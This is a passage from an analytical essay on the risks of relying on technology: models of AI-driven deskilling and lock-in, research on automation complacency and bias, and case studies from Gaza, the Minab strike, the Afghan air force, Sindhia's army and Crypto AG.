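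The trap arises only if someone other than the worker decides how much work to give AI, or if the person deciding has different aims. Caosun and Aral's main example is a manager who expects to stay for about three years, represented by a discount rate of 0.33. In the worked example with α = 1, this manager hands over 26% of the work, about twice what the worker would choose. Output rises from 1 to 1.19, falls below its original level after about four and a half years, and settles at 0.93. Discounted at the manager's rate, future output is worth 3.24 with AI and 3.03 without it, so the manager gains by adopting it. At the worker's rate of 0.1, it is worth 9.97 with AI and 10 without it, so the worker ends up slightly worse off.

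Caosun and Aral note that long-term shareholders can have the same conflict with the managers who run their company. An organization can thus be in the trap as well as its workers. Its owners lose because they let managers with a shorter horizon decide, so adoption is rational for the manager but not for the organization. As a remedy, Caosun and Aral suggest making part of managers' bonuses depend on their workers' skills several years later.

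Workers may also value their skills for reasons the firm ignores, such as the chance of a job elsewhere. Suppose the firm is as patient as the worker and hands over 12.5% of the work to AI, as in the original example. The worker is still in the trap if the value of a unit of skill outside the job is more than about a sixth of its value in the job. In this case the firm's discounted output is higher with AI, so only the worker loses.

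When β is not 1, the best level of AI use depends on the worker's skill. If β is above 1, skilled workers get more out of AI and use it more. Workers who lose skill through heavy use then have less reason to rely on AI, so they use it less. If β is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most from AI and use it most, so they lose more skill and have still more reason to use it. Under some conditions, the workforce splits permanently. In one of Caosun and Aral's simulations, workers who start below about a third of full skill end up with none, while the others reach their full potential.

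This split threatens an organization's supply of future experts, because juniors are the most likely to start below the dividing line. A more impatient manager raises the line, so some juniors who would have become experts if left to choose for themselves instead lose all their skill. Caosun and Aral therefore suggest letting people learn a whole job before they get the tool.

### Why adopters do not simply go back

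In the worked example, an adopter whose output has settled at 0.984 could stop using AI and eventually return to 1. Its output would first fall to 0.875, which is what its weakened staff can produce unaided, and would take another 6.9 years to get back to 0.984. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of its future output is 9.69 if it stops and 9.84 if it continues. Continuing is therefore rational for the same reason adopting was, even though the organization now produces less than one that never adopted AI.

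*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a similar obstacle in a population of workers. Those who work without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, which rises towards 1 with practice. AI users earn a fixed amount, b, whatever their skill, and their skill decays towards zero. From time to time, each worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working, without considering the future effects. Copying is more likely if the colleague earns more.

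A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, meaning AI-assisted work earns more than expert work. If skills never eroded, the population would return to unaided work as soon as b fell below 1. When skills erode, b must fall much further before the population returns.

To find it, Lambiotte imagines a population in which everyone uses AI and one person stops. This "holdout" starts with almost no skill and earns little. As the holdout relearns, others become more likely to copy, but the holdout may go back to AI before anyone does. Anyone who copies also starts with almost no skill. Unaided work spreads only if each holdout converts more than one other person, on average, before going back to AI. That happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent working unaided, is greater than b.

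The average depends on ρ, the ratio of how fast skills adapt to how often people change their way of working. At ρ = 0.4, a population that has lost its skill returns to expert work only if b falls below 0.32. If b is between 0.32 and 1, that population stays with AI, while a population of experts stays expert. This is lock-in, because with the same tool at the same price, the state a population stays in depends only on its history. The locked-in population can be much worse off. At b = 0.6, everyone who uses AI earns 0.6, while a population of experts would earn 1.

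A temporary advantage can be enough to cause a lasting shift to AI use. Lambiotte simulated a population that mostly worked unaided when the benefit of AI, b, was 0.6, then temporarily raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. Every simulated population returned to unaided work when the increase lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

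Lambiotte's workers adopt AI when it really is better than expert work. They are harmed only if it becomes worse or more expensive after they have lost the alternative. In Caosun and Aral's model, by contrast, the tool never changes, and the adopter accepts the loss of skill in advance.

The point of return depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget, although faster forgetting means that a shorter temporary advantage can lock a population in. Training for people who return to unaided work should therefore make a return possible at higher values of b. The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% used AI and average skill was 0.6. Populations in which many of the unaided workers were skilled returned to unaided work, while those in which AI users held most of the skill ended with everyone using AI. A few practising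 experts can thus make a return possible even when the average level of skill does not show it.

The figure of 0.32 depends on the assumptions. If people choose a way of working at random in 2% of their reviews, instead of copying a colleague, the range in which both states persist shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. It also shrinks when people stick with their decisions for longer. When colleagues' earnings only weakly influence whom people copy, the point of return is approximately ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.29 at ρ = 0.4 but 0.8 at ρ = 4. A profession whose members start and stop using AI individually is therefore easier to lock in than a firm whose management can order everyone to practise for a year. The Finnish accounting firm recovered its expertise after its management replaced the software, without relying on employees to copy one another.

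Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, reach a similar result with a model that includes crowding. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and each piece is worth less. Crowding discourages adoption, and lock-in occurs only if the erosion of skill outweighs it. In a simplified version that gives everyone the average skill, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises to about 0.925 of what an expert earns unaided, and falls back only when the benefit drops to about 0.325. When the model tracks each person's skill, and skills adapt about as fast as people change their way of working, the gap between the two thresholds narrows to between about 0.79 and 0.96. It narrows because people who work unaided keep more skill than the average person, so unaided work stays attractive for longer. If skills adapt fast enough, the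 gap disappears.

In both population models, going back is harder than adopting, but how much harder depends on how fast people relearn and how often they switch. The gap between the thresholds for adopting and going back ranges from most of the scale to almost nothing. Neither model sets these rates from data on AI users, so it is unknown which end of the range real workplaces are closer to.

### Improving AI, unmeasured rates and missing rivals

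Caosun and Aral assume that the quality of the AI stays fixed, which is hard to defend over the seven years that adoption takes to become harmful in their worked example. They acknowledge that α tends to rise as AI improves. If an adopter's α starts at 1 and passes 1.25 within a few years, the adopter may never fall behind the abstainer. Meanwhile, the β channel can weaken because people check the tool's work less as they get used to it, so a deployment that would once have produced a permanent gain could move into steady-state loss even if the software doesn't change.

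AI can also become more reliable without becoming more capable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates reliability from capability in a two-period model. The AI outperforms the worker when it works but sometimes fails, and the firm decides how much to involve the worker. Involvement lowers output now but preserves the skill needed when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs this fallback less often and has less reason to give up output to maintain it. But workers in the model build skill best with a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when reliability is neither very low nor very high.

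Caosun and Aral show in an appendix that steady-state loss also occurs under more general equations than the ones they use. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, start from different assumptions, with short-sighted users who choose how much effort to make, and also find that more AI assistance can lower long-run productivity. More assistance raises output at any given level of skill, but people make less effort, learn less and become less skilled. Even without deskilling, if an unreliable tool starts to produce better work when it succeeds but still fails just as often, users may cut their effort so much that average output falls.

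Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill. The call-centre workers who kept what they had learned from an AI assistant are a counterexample. When workers learn from a tool, adopting it can raise both output and skill, and the trade-off disappears. The model also leaves out new skills, such as judging AI output, which could make up for the lost ones.

Few of the quantities in these models have been measured. Caosun and Aral point out that nobody can observe α or β directly. They offer only rough signs, for example that β is probably high where experienced workers use a tool more than juniors do on the same task. They also name jobs that may suffer steady-state loss, such as entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting, but only as illustrations.

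*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and an AI that takes over more tasks each year. Catrinescu sets the productivity gains to match experiments from 2023 to 2025, but assumes the pace of adoption and has no measured rate for how fast expert knowledge passes into AI systems. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks the AI does not cover, and there are fewer of these each year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of seniors. The loss then reaches 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend heavily on the unmeasured rate. The more general reason for the delay is that the firm can rely on experts it trained before it adopted AI.

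Rival firms are mostly missing from these models. Caosun and Aral model one firm and one worker, so their adopter has no competitor that abstains. Singh and colleagues include two firms, but the firms compete for workers who prefer jobs that build their skills. In some cases one firm invests in skill while its rival draws on the resulting labour pool, so a firm can suffer less from deskilling than its own use of AI would suggest. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, describe a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which competition can push firms to adopt more AI than is good for the economy as a whole. That model covers a single period, so it has no later stage in which an adopter's skills decline and an abstainer could take its customers.

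## Loss of vigilance when machines are trusted to watch or decide

People can keep all their skills and still fail to catch a machine's mistakes. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. Automation bias means following the system's advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who could find a tumour unaided might miss it because she only glances at a scan that the software has marked clear.

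Vigilance can lapse within half an hour, much faster than skills fade, and the lapse does no harm until the machine makes a mistake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency and bias as overlapping problems centered on attention. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong prompt. Both experts and novices are susceptible. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second reviewer is not a dependable safeguard.

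### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation of why people make poor supervisors of machines. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

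Taking over requires skills that fade without use, as the airline pilots' navigation errors suggested. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching lacks that knowledge when an alarm goes off, and must act quickly on very little information.

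After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. The operator is unlikely to notice after a long period in which everything has worked. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

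Bainbridge considered another problem more serious. A firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the decisions as the computer makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement, which the firm had thought inadequate.

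A more reliable machine can make the remaining failures harder to catch, because operators have less reason to expect a failure and less experience dealing with one. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings stay normal until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, and suggests that the most successful ones may need the greatest investment in operator training.

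A more reliable machine can make an organization safer even if its operators become less vigilant. If the machine misses a share m of problems and people catch a share c of those, then m(1 − c) get through. Suppose a machine misses 10 problems in 100 and an alert operator catches 80% of them, so two get through. If a better machine misses only two but nobody is checking, two still get through. A machine that misses only one is safer than the first machine and its alert operator, even with nobody checking. In this model, lost vigilance offsets some of the benefit of reliability, but produces a net loss only if 1 − c grows by a larger factor than m shrinks, or if the remaining failures are unusually serious.

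### Watching a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people operated a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

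*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an earlier version with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute period, each visible as a pointer drifting from the middle of one of four gauges. The system caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting. Participants knew it was not completely reliable and they had to catch what it missed.

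In the 1993 experiment, people whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four fifths. The difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. Lack of skill does not explain it, because both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they monitored by hand in the earlier version of the experiment. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of that version, the constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

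At those rates, the person and the system together would catch about 92% of malfunctions if the system always worked at its high setting, and about 94% if it alternated. The alternating system was worse on its own, but the combined result would be slightly better because the people using it paid more attention.

The experiment supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. In the earlier version, people whose system missed seven malfunctions in every period were no better at catching them than people whose system missed two. The system's steady behaviour made people complacent, and its level of reliability made no difference within this range. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that systems more than 99% reliable might lead to worse results after a complete failure, but they did not test any.

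Complacency also disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The participants with three tasks may have given their attention to the two that no machine was doing. This is sensible for a busy person, but employers often buy automation so that the same staff can do other work, which recreates the conditions in which people missed most failures.

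### Following wrong advice

Wrong advice can do more damage than a missed alarm, because it gives people a specific mistake to make. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

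Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that comparison for brain scans, with nine readers examining 20 cases both with and without AI. Of the scans on which the software wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers judged 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers judged 63.3% unremarkable both times.

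Language models add fluent explanations to their suggestions, which might make errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter, reports that the flawed advice contained errors on three of the six cases, and that average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. If the errors affected accuracy only on those three cases,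 accuracy on them was about 62%.

| Task and people | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | Not tested |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | Not tested |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | Not tested |
| False alarms on brain scans, inexperienced readers | Does not apply | 23.3% | 63.3% |
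| False alarms on brain scans, moderately experienced | Does not apply | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| False alarms on brain scans, very experienced | Does not apply | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Diagnosis with ChatGPT, trained physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) | No unaided group |

The rows for brain scans give the share of scans that readers judged unremarkable, and the other rows give accuracy. In most rows, results differ greatly between correct and wrong advice, but a person can follow bad advice and still do better with the tool overall. If C is accuracy with correct advice, W is accuracy with wrong advice, and the advice is wrong in a share e of cases, average accuracy with the tool is (1 − e)C + eW. This is higher than U, the person's accuracy alone, as long as e is below (C − U)/(C − W). If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 70% alone (an invented figure), the tool would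 help them whenever it was wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases. The suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, and ChatGPT's were wrong in half of the physicians' cases. Those rates are suitable for an experiment, but a hospital would probably stop using a product that was wrong so often.

Studies can also exaggerate automation bias by counting mistakes that people would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, though some residents might have given the same answer without the AI.

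Trials that compare all aided work with all unaided work avoid both problems. In the colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites, for example, the gain in detection already reflects any growths that doctors missed because the software did not mark them, so automation bias in that setting has reduced the benefit but not cancelled it.

### Israel before 7 October 2023

A whole organization can become complacent and remove the people who would respond if a machine failed. In 2021 Israel completed a new barrier around Gaza that combined a fence and an underground wall with cameras, radar, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke through it in dozens of places and killed about 1,200 people. Days later, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had believed the barrier and its remote systems made a large incursion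 almost impossible, so they thought they needed fewer soldiers nearby. The attackers used drones to disable communications towers and remote-controlled guns, and the soldiers on the border could not make up for the loss.

The rival explanation is that Israeli leaders misjudged what Hamas wanted. The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, concluded that the military had believed Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a full-scale war. Its planners expected an invasion through eight border points at worst, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

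Israeli officers already had much of the evidence that could have corrected this belief. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that they had obtained a roughly 40-page Hamas attack plan more than a year before the attack and had judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, and a superior dismissed the warning. Soldiers who monitored the border cameras said afterwards that they had reported suspicious activity for months.

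These people were vigilant, and the technology gave them evidence to report. Their superiors rejected the reports because they conflicted with a theory about Hamas's intentions. Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973, when its intelligence chiefs discounted Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war, and a sensor fence played no part in that failure. The mistaken assumption therefore explains the surprise better than automation complacency does. Trust in the barrier helps explain why so few soldiers were in place to stop the attack once it began. Each belief also made the other seem safer, since an army that thinks its fence will hold has less reason to worry about misjudging its enemy's plans.

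The barrier's record on ordinary days was a poor guide to its performance in an attack. The calculation with m and c assumes that failures happen by chance, but Hamas had studied the system and chose when and where to make it fail. When an attacker can do this, a low average failure rate does little to protect an organization that has given up its fallback.

### The strike on the school in Minab

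On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, although other counts differ. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

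Officials and other unnamed sources have given the press several accounts of what went wrong:

- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
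- In July, three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.
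- In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had named three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Bloomberg reported that Maven proposed the target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true, because software can work as designed and still propose a school as a target if its data label the school a naval base. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision.

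Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. The Associated Press (2026) noted in early July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school. Until the findings appear, outsiders cannot check what Maven recommended, what information the reviewers saw, how long they had, or who dismissed the warnings.

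Whether this was automation bias depends on those details. If the reviewers saw only old information that all described a base, they had no contrary evidence to ignore, and the data was at fault. If they skipped checks because Maven's targets were usually sound, they were complacent. The CNN account fits neither description well, because it says the automated platform issued a warning and people overrode it to save time.

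AI may still have contributed by increasing the number of targets that people had to review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to check targets is "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error. The public evidence supports pressure for speed and outdated intelligence as causes better than it supports excessive trust in the software. Maven also made US forces much faster, although Feldstein doubts that hitting more targets faster brought them closer to winning.

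### Remedies and their results

Training has a poor record of preventing these failures. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial followed wrong advice despite their 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Long experience with the task itself gave more protection in both imaging studies.

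Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their decisions made no difference, although pilots who personally felt accountable did check the automation more.

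Varying the machine's reliability produced the largest improvement in the laboratory, from about a third of failures caught to about four fifths. An organization that copied this directly would have to make its machine worse part of the time. Giving a task back to people at intervals avoids that drawback. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and their performance did not suffer significantly when they returned to manual work. This suggests that switching does little harm, but the experiment did not test whether it kept people more alert to failures.

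Managers can also plant errors to see whether anyone catches them. Similarly, airport security services project images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators will stop trusting it. She cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. More failures may not help either, since people in the monitoring experiment were no more watchful with seven failures in each period than with two. But they got no signal when they missed a failure, because the computer silently corrected it after ten seconds. Planted errors may work better if people learn at once what they missed.

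Lewis recommends assessing the effects of operations afterwards, because an army otherwise cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. If the people who run the operations see the results, these assessments can stop an organization from repeating a mistake, though they cannot prevent the first one.

Bainbridge proposes that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Adopters that want the technology for its speed lose the most by doing this. An army that slows its targeting software so that officers can examine each target gives up part of the advantage it bought the software for, and a rival that accepts more mistakes may keep that advantage.

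## Dependence on technology that others supply, control or can attack

An organization can become less secure because outsiders control the technology it uses, even if its staff stay skilled and alert. Dependence on a technology is vulnerable if a supplier can withdraw the technology, an enemy can compromise it, or one fault can disable it for many users at once.

A supplier's withdrawal does the most harm to an adopter that can no longer work well without the technology, like the invented insurance firm Alder. The supplier may leave during the crisis for which the adopter acquired the technology, since a war can cause both the crisis and the withdrawal. Years of good service in peacetime are then poor evidence about the risk of withdrawal.

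Compromise is harder to notice, because the technology keeps working while an enemy reads what passes through it or prepares to disable it. Adopters that entrust more secrets to the system lose more, and people who trust a working system too much have little reason to check it.

Organizations that share a technology can all lose it at once even if nobody attacks it. Suppose 100 hospitals use different software, and each has an independent 1% chance each year of losing its computers for a day. On average, this happens to one hospital a year, and its neighbours can take its patients. The chance that it happens to more than five in the same year is about 1 in 2,000. If all 100 use the same software, with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still one hospital a year, but all 100 lose their computers on the same day, on average once in 100 years, and none can take another's patients.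 A hospital could not tell from its own record of failures which of the two situations it was in.

### The Afghan air force

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's security forces, which collapsed quickly without a sustained US military presence, according to the closing report of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR, 2026). In August 2021 the Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes causes including an air force that could not maintain its own aircraft.

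Afghan mechanics knew the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter, and in 2017 the NATO command that trained them expected them to be able to maintain it without help by 2019. The United States was already replacing it with the more complex American Black Hawk. The training command attributed the switch to US protests against Russia's annexation of Crimea and a lack of Russian spare parts. With the switch, the expected date of self-sufficiency moved back to at least 2030. In late 2020, Afghans did 95% of the maintenance on the Mi-17 but at most 40% on any other aircraft, according to SIGAR's interim report *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022).

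The United States began withdrawing the maintenance contractors in May 2021. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months. Taliban attacks on the roads had forced the army to supply many bases by air. With fewer helicopters flying, soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition, and some died because no helicopter could evacuate them. The commandos, Afghanistan's best troops, were equipped for missions of up to 72 hours, but commanders kept them in the field for longer to defend checkpoints. The departing contractors had also run the computer system that recorded the army's supplies, and Afghan staff had almost no access to it without them.

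"We built that army to run on contractor support," the retired US general David Barno told SIGAR about the Afghan army. The Pentagon noted in 2020 that American forces also use maintenance contractors, but SIGAR called the comparison faulty because the Americans rely on contractors from their own country, while the Afghans relied on foreign ones.

SIGAR warned the Pentagon in January 2021 that the Afghan air force would collapse without American aid, training and maintenance, PBS reported after the government declassified the warning. President Ashraf Ghani reportedly did not understand the extent of this dependence until the final months. According to an official close to him, commanders had told him their forces carried out 95% of operations independently. He took this to include supply, reconnaissance and intelligence, which the Americans still provided.

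The loss of contractors was one of many causes. In its interim report, SIGAR ranked the US decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important, largely because it destroyed morale. US airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the United States signed its withdrawal agreement with the Taliban. Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists, and his government had no national security strategy for the period after the withdrawal. SIGAR also lists older problems such as corruption, ethnic tension and inexperienced foreign advisers. The Taliban took most districts through negotiated surrenders, and many of the soldiers who gave up had gone months without pay.

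Grounded helicopters cannot explain all of this, though they probably made surrender more attractive to soldiers who expected neither supplies nor rescue. The Defense and State Departments mostly declined to answer SIGAR's questions, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame the Americans. The Defense Department later disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions.

Having aircraft did not in itself weaken the Afghan forces. SIGAR calls the air force their greatest advantage over the Taliban, so without one they would probably have lost ground sooner. It is more useful to compare the air force they had with one that had kept its Mi-17s. That force would still have needed foreign money and Russian parts, but its own mechanics could have kept more of its aircraft flying after the contractors left. The Afghan government had little say in the choice of aircraft, because from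 2005 the United States alone decided what equipment Afghan forces needed. The Taliban are not an example of a force that chose to do without aircraft, since they could not have acquired a comparable air force.

### Sindhia's European officers

An army can also depend on foreigners to lead it. Daulat Rao Sindhia was the strongest ruler among the Marathas, who dominated much of central and western India. His predecessor had hired European officers to raise infantry battalions with muskets, European drill and strong artillery, and by 1803 other Indian rulers envied this force. That year the British East India Company went to war with Sindhia and defeated him. Pemble (2009), in *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War*, calls the defeat historic because it confirmed the British as heirs to the supremacy of the Mughal emperors.

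When war began, the British governor-general offered terms to officers who left Maratha service, and many accepted. Pierre Perron, the Frenchman who commanded Sindhia's army in northern India, surrendered to the British in September. Yashwant Rao Holkar, a rival Maratha ruler, executed three British officers in his service who wanted to accept the offer.

Sindhia's battalions fought on. At Assaye, on 23 September, they inflicted more than 1,500 casualties on a much smaller British army but lost. By the battle of Laswari, on 1 November, most of the European officers had gone, but the Indian infantry and gunners still resisted fiercely. Gerard Lake, the British commander, wrote that the result would have been very doubtful if French officers had led them. His account suggests that Sindhia's soldiers had kept their skills but lacked experienced commanders, though Lake had reason to praise an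 enemy he had just beaten.

Some contemporaries thought Sindhia should never have adopted European-style infantry. Arthur Wellesley, the victor of Assaye and later Duke of Wellington, believed the Marathas would have been more dangerous if they had fought only as cavalry, in their older style. Infantry with heavy guns moved slowly enough for the British to bring it to battle, while horsemen could avoid battle and attack supply lines. The Holkar ruler of the day also long opposed introducing the new infantry, according to James Grant Duff's *A History of the Mahrattas*.

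The historian Randolf Cooper disputes the British explanation of the war. *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, a review of his book by the British defence institute RUSI, commends it for weighing Western and Indian perspectives. Cooper regards 1803 as the high point of Maratha military power and rejects the idea that the British won through better discipline, drill or technology. He argues that the two sides were competing for control of South Asia's military economy, in which rulers bid for soldiers, officers, credit and supplies. The governor-general's offer fits this account, since it let the British weaken Sindhia's army without defeating it. Cavalry might have had a similar weakness, because horsemen also served for pay.

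Later fighting gives the cavalry theory only partial support. In 1804 Holkar's forces turned a British column's retreat into a disaster, but Lake then surprised his cavalry at Farrukhabad, and Holkar made peace in 1805. Holkar also had infantry and artillery by then, so his campaign does not cleanly test the theory. Raghuji Bhonsle of Nagpur, who had no infantry under European officers in the mid-1790s, lost alongside Sindhia in 1803. On balance, the evidence suggests that the battalions made Sindhia stronger, and that he lost part of the gain because he had not trained enough officers who would stay with him in a war against Britain.

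### Crypto AG's cipher machines

Sindhia could see his officers leave, but the governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, had no such warning. The firm sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. A classified CIA history obtained by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF showed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its devices so that they could easily break the codes. Each agency held half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA was the sole owner from 30 June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, which advised on the investigation.

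A cipher machine encrypts a message with a secret key, and an outsider should have to try an impossibly large number of keys to read it. A designer can weaken the method so that there are far fewer possibilities to try, while the output still looks random to the buyer. Messages still arrive and decode correctly, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the weakness. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that US codebreakers read came from Crypto's machines.

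The harm to a buyer depends on what it would have done otherwise. It could have bought from another firm, but without expert cryptographers it could not have told whether that firm's machines were secure. It could have designed its own, but that required the same experts, and a poor design might have let its neighbours, as well as the Americans, read its messages. The Soviet Union and China had such experts and never became Crypto customers.

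Smaller states could have encrypted their routine traffic by machine and used one-time pads for their most sensitive messages. With a one-time pad, the sender adds a key at least as long as the message, and the receiver subtracts it. If the key is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice, an eavesdropper learns nothing except the message's length, because every possible message of that length corresponds to some key. Using pads for everything would have been slow and expensive for a busy foreign ministry, since couriers have to deliver as much key as there will be text.

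Crypto's machines still had some value. Indian and Pakistani diplomats could probably use them to hide messages from each other, as long as the CIA and the West Germans did not share what they read. A country that would otherwise have used a weak cipher may have lost little by adopting them. Iran was much worse off, because the machines exposed its messages to the United States, one of its main adversaries. Any buyer that trusted the machines with secrets it would otherwise have sent by courier lost security by adopting them.

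### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

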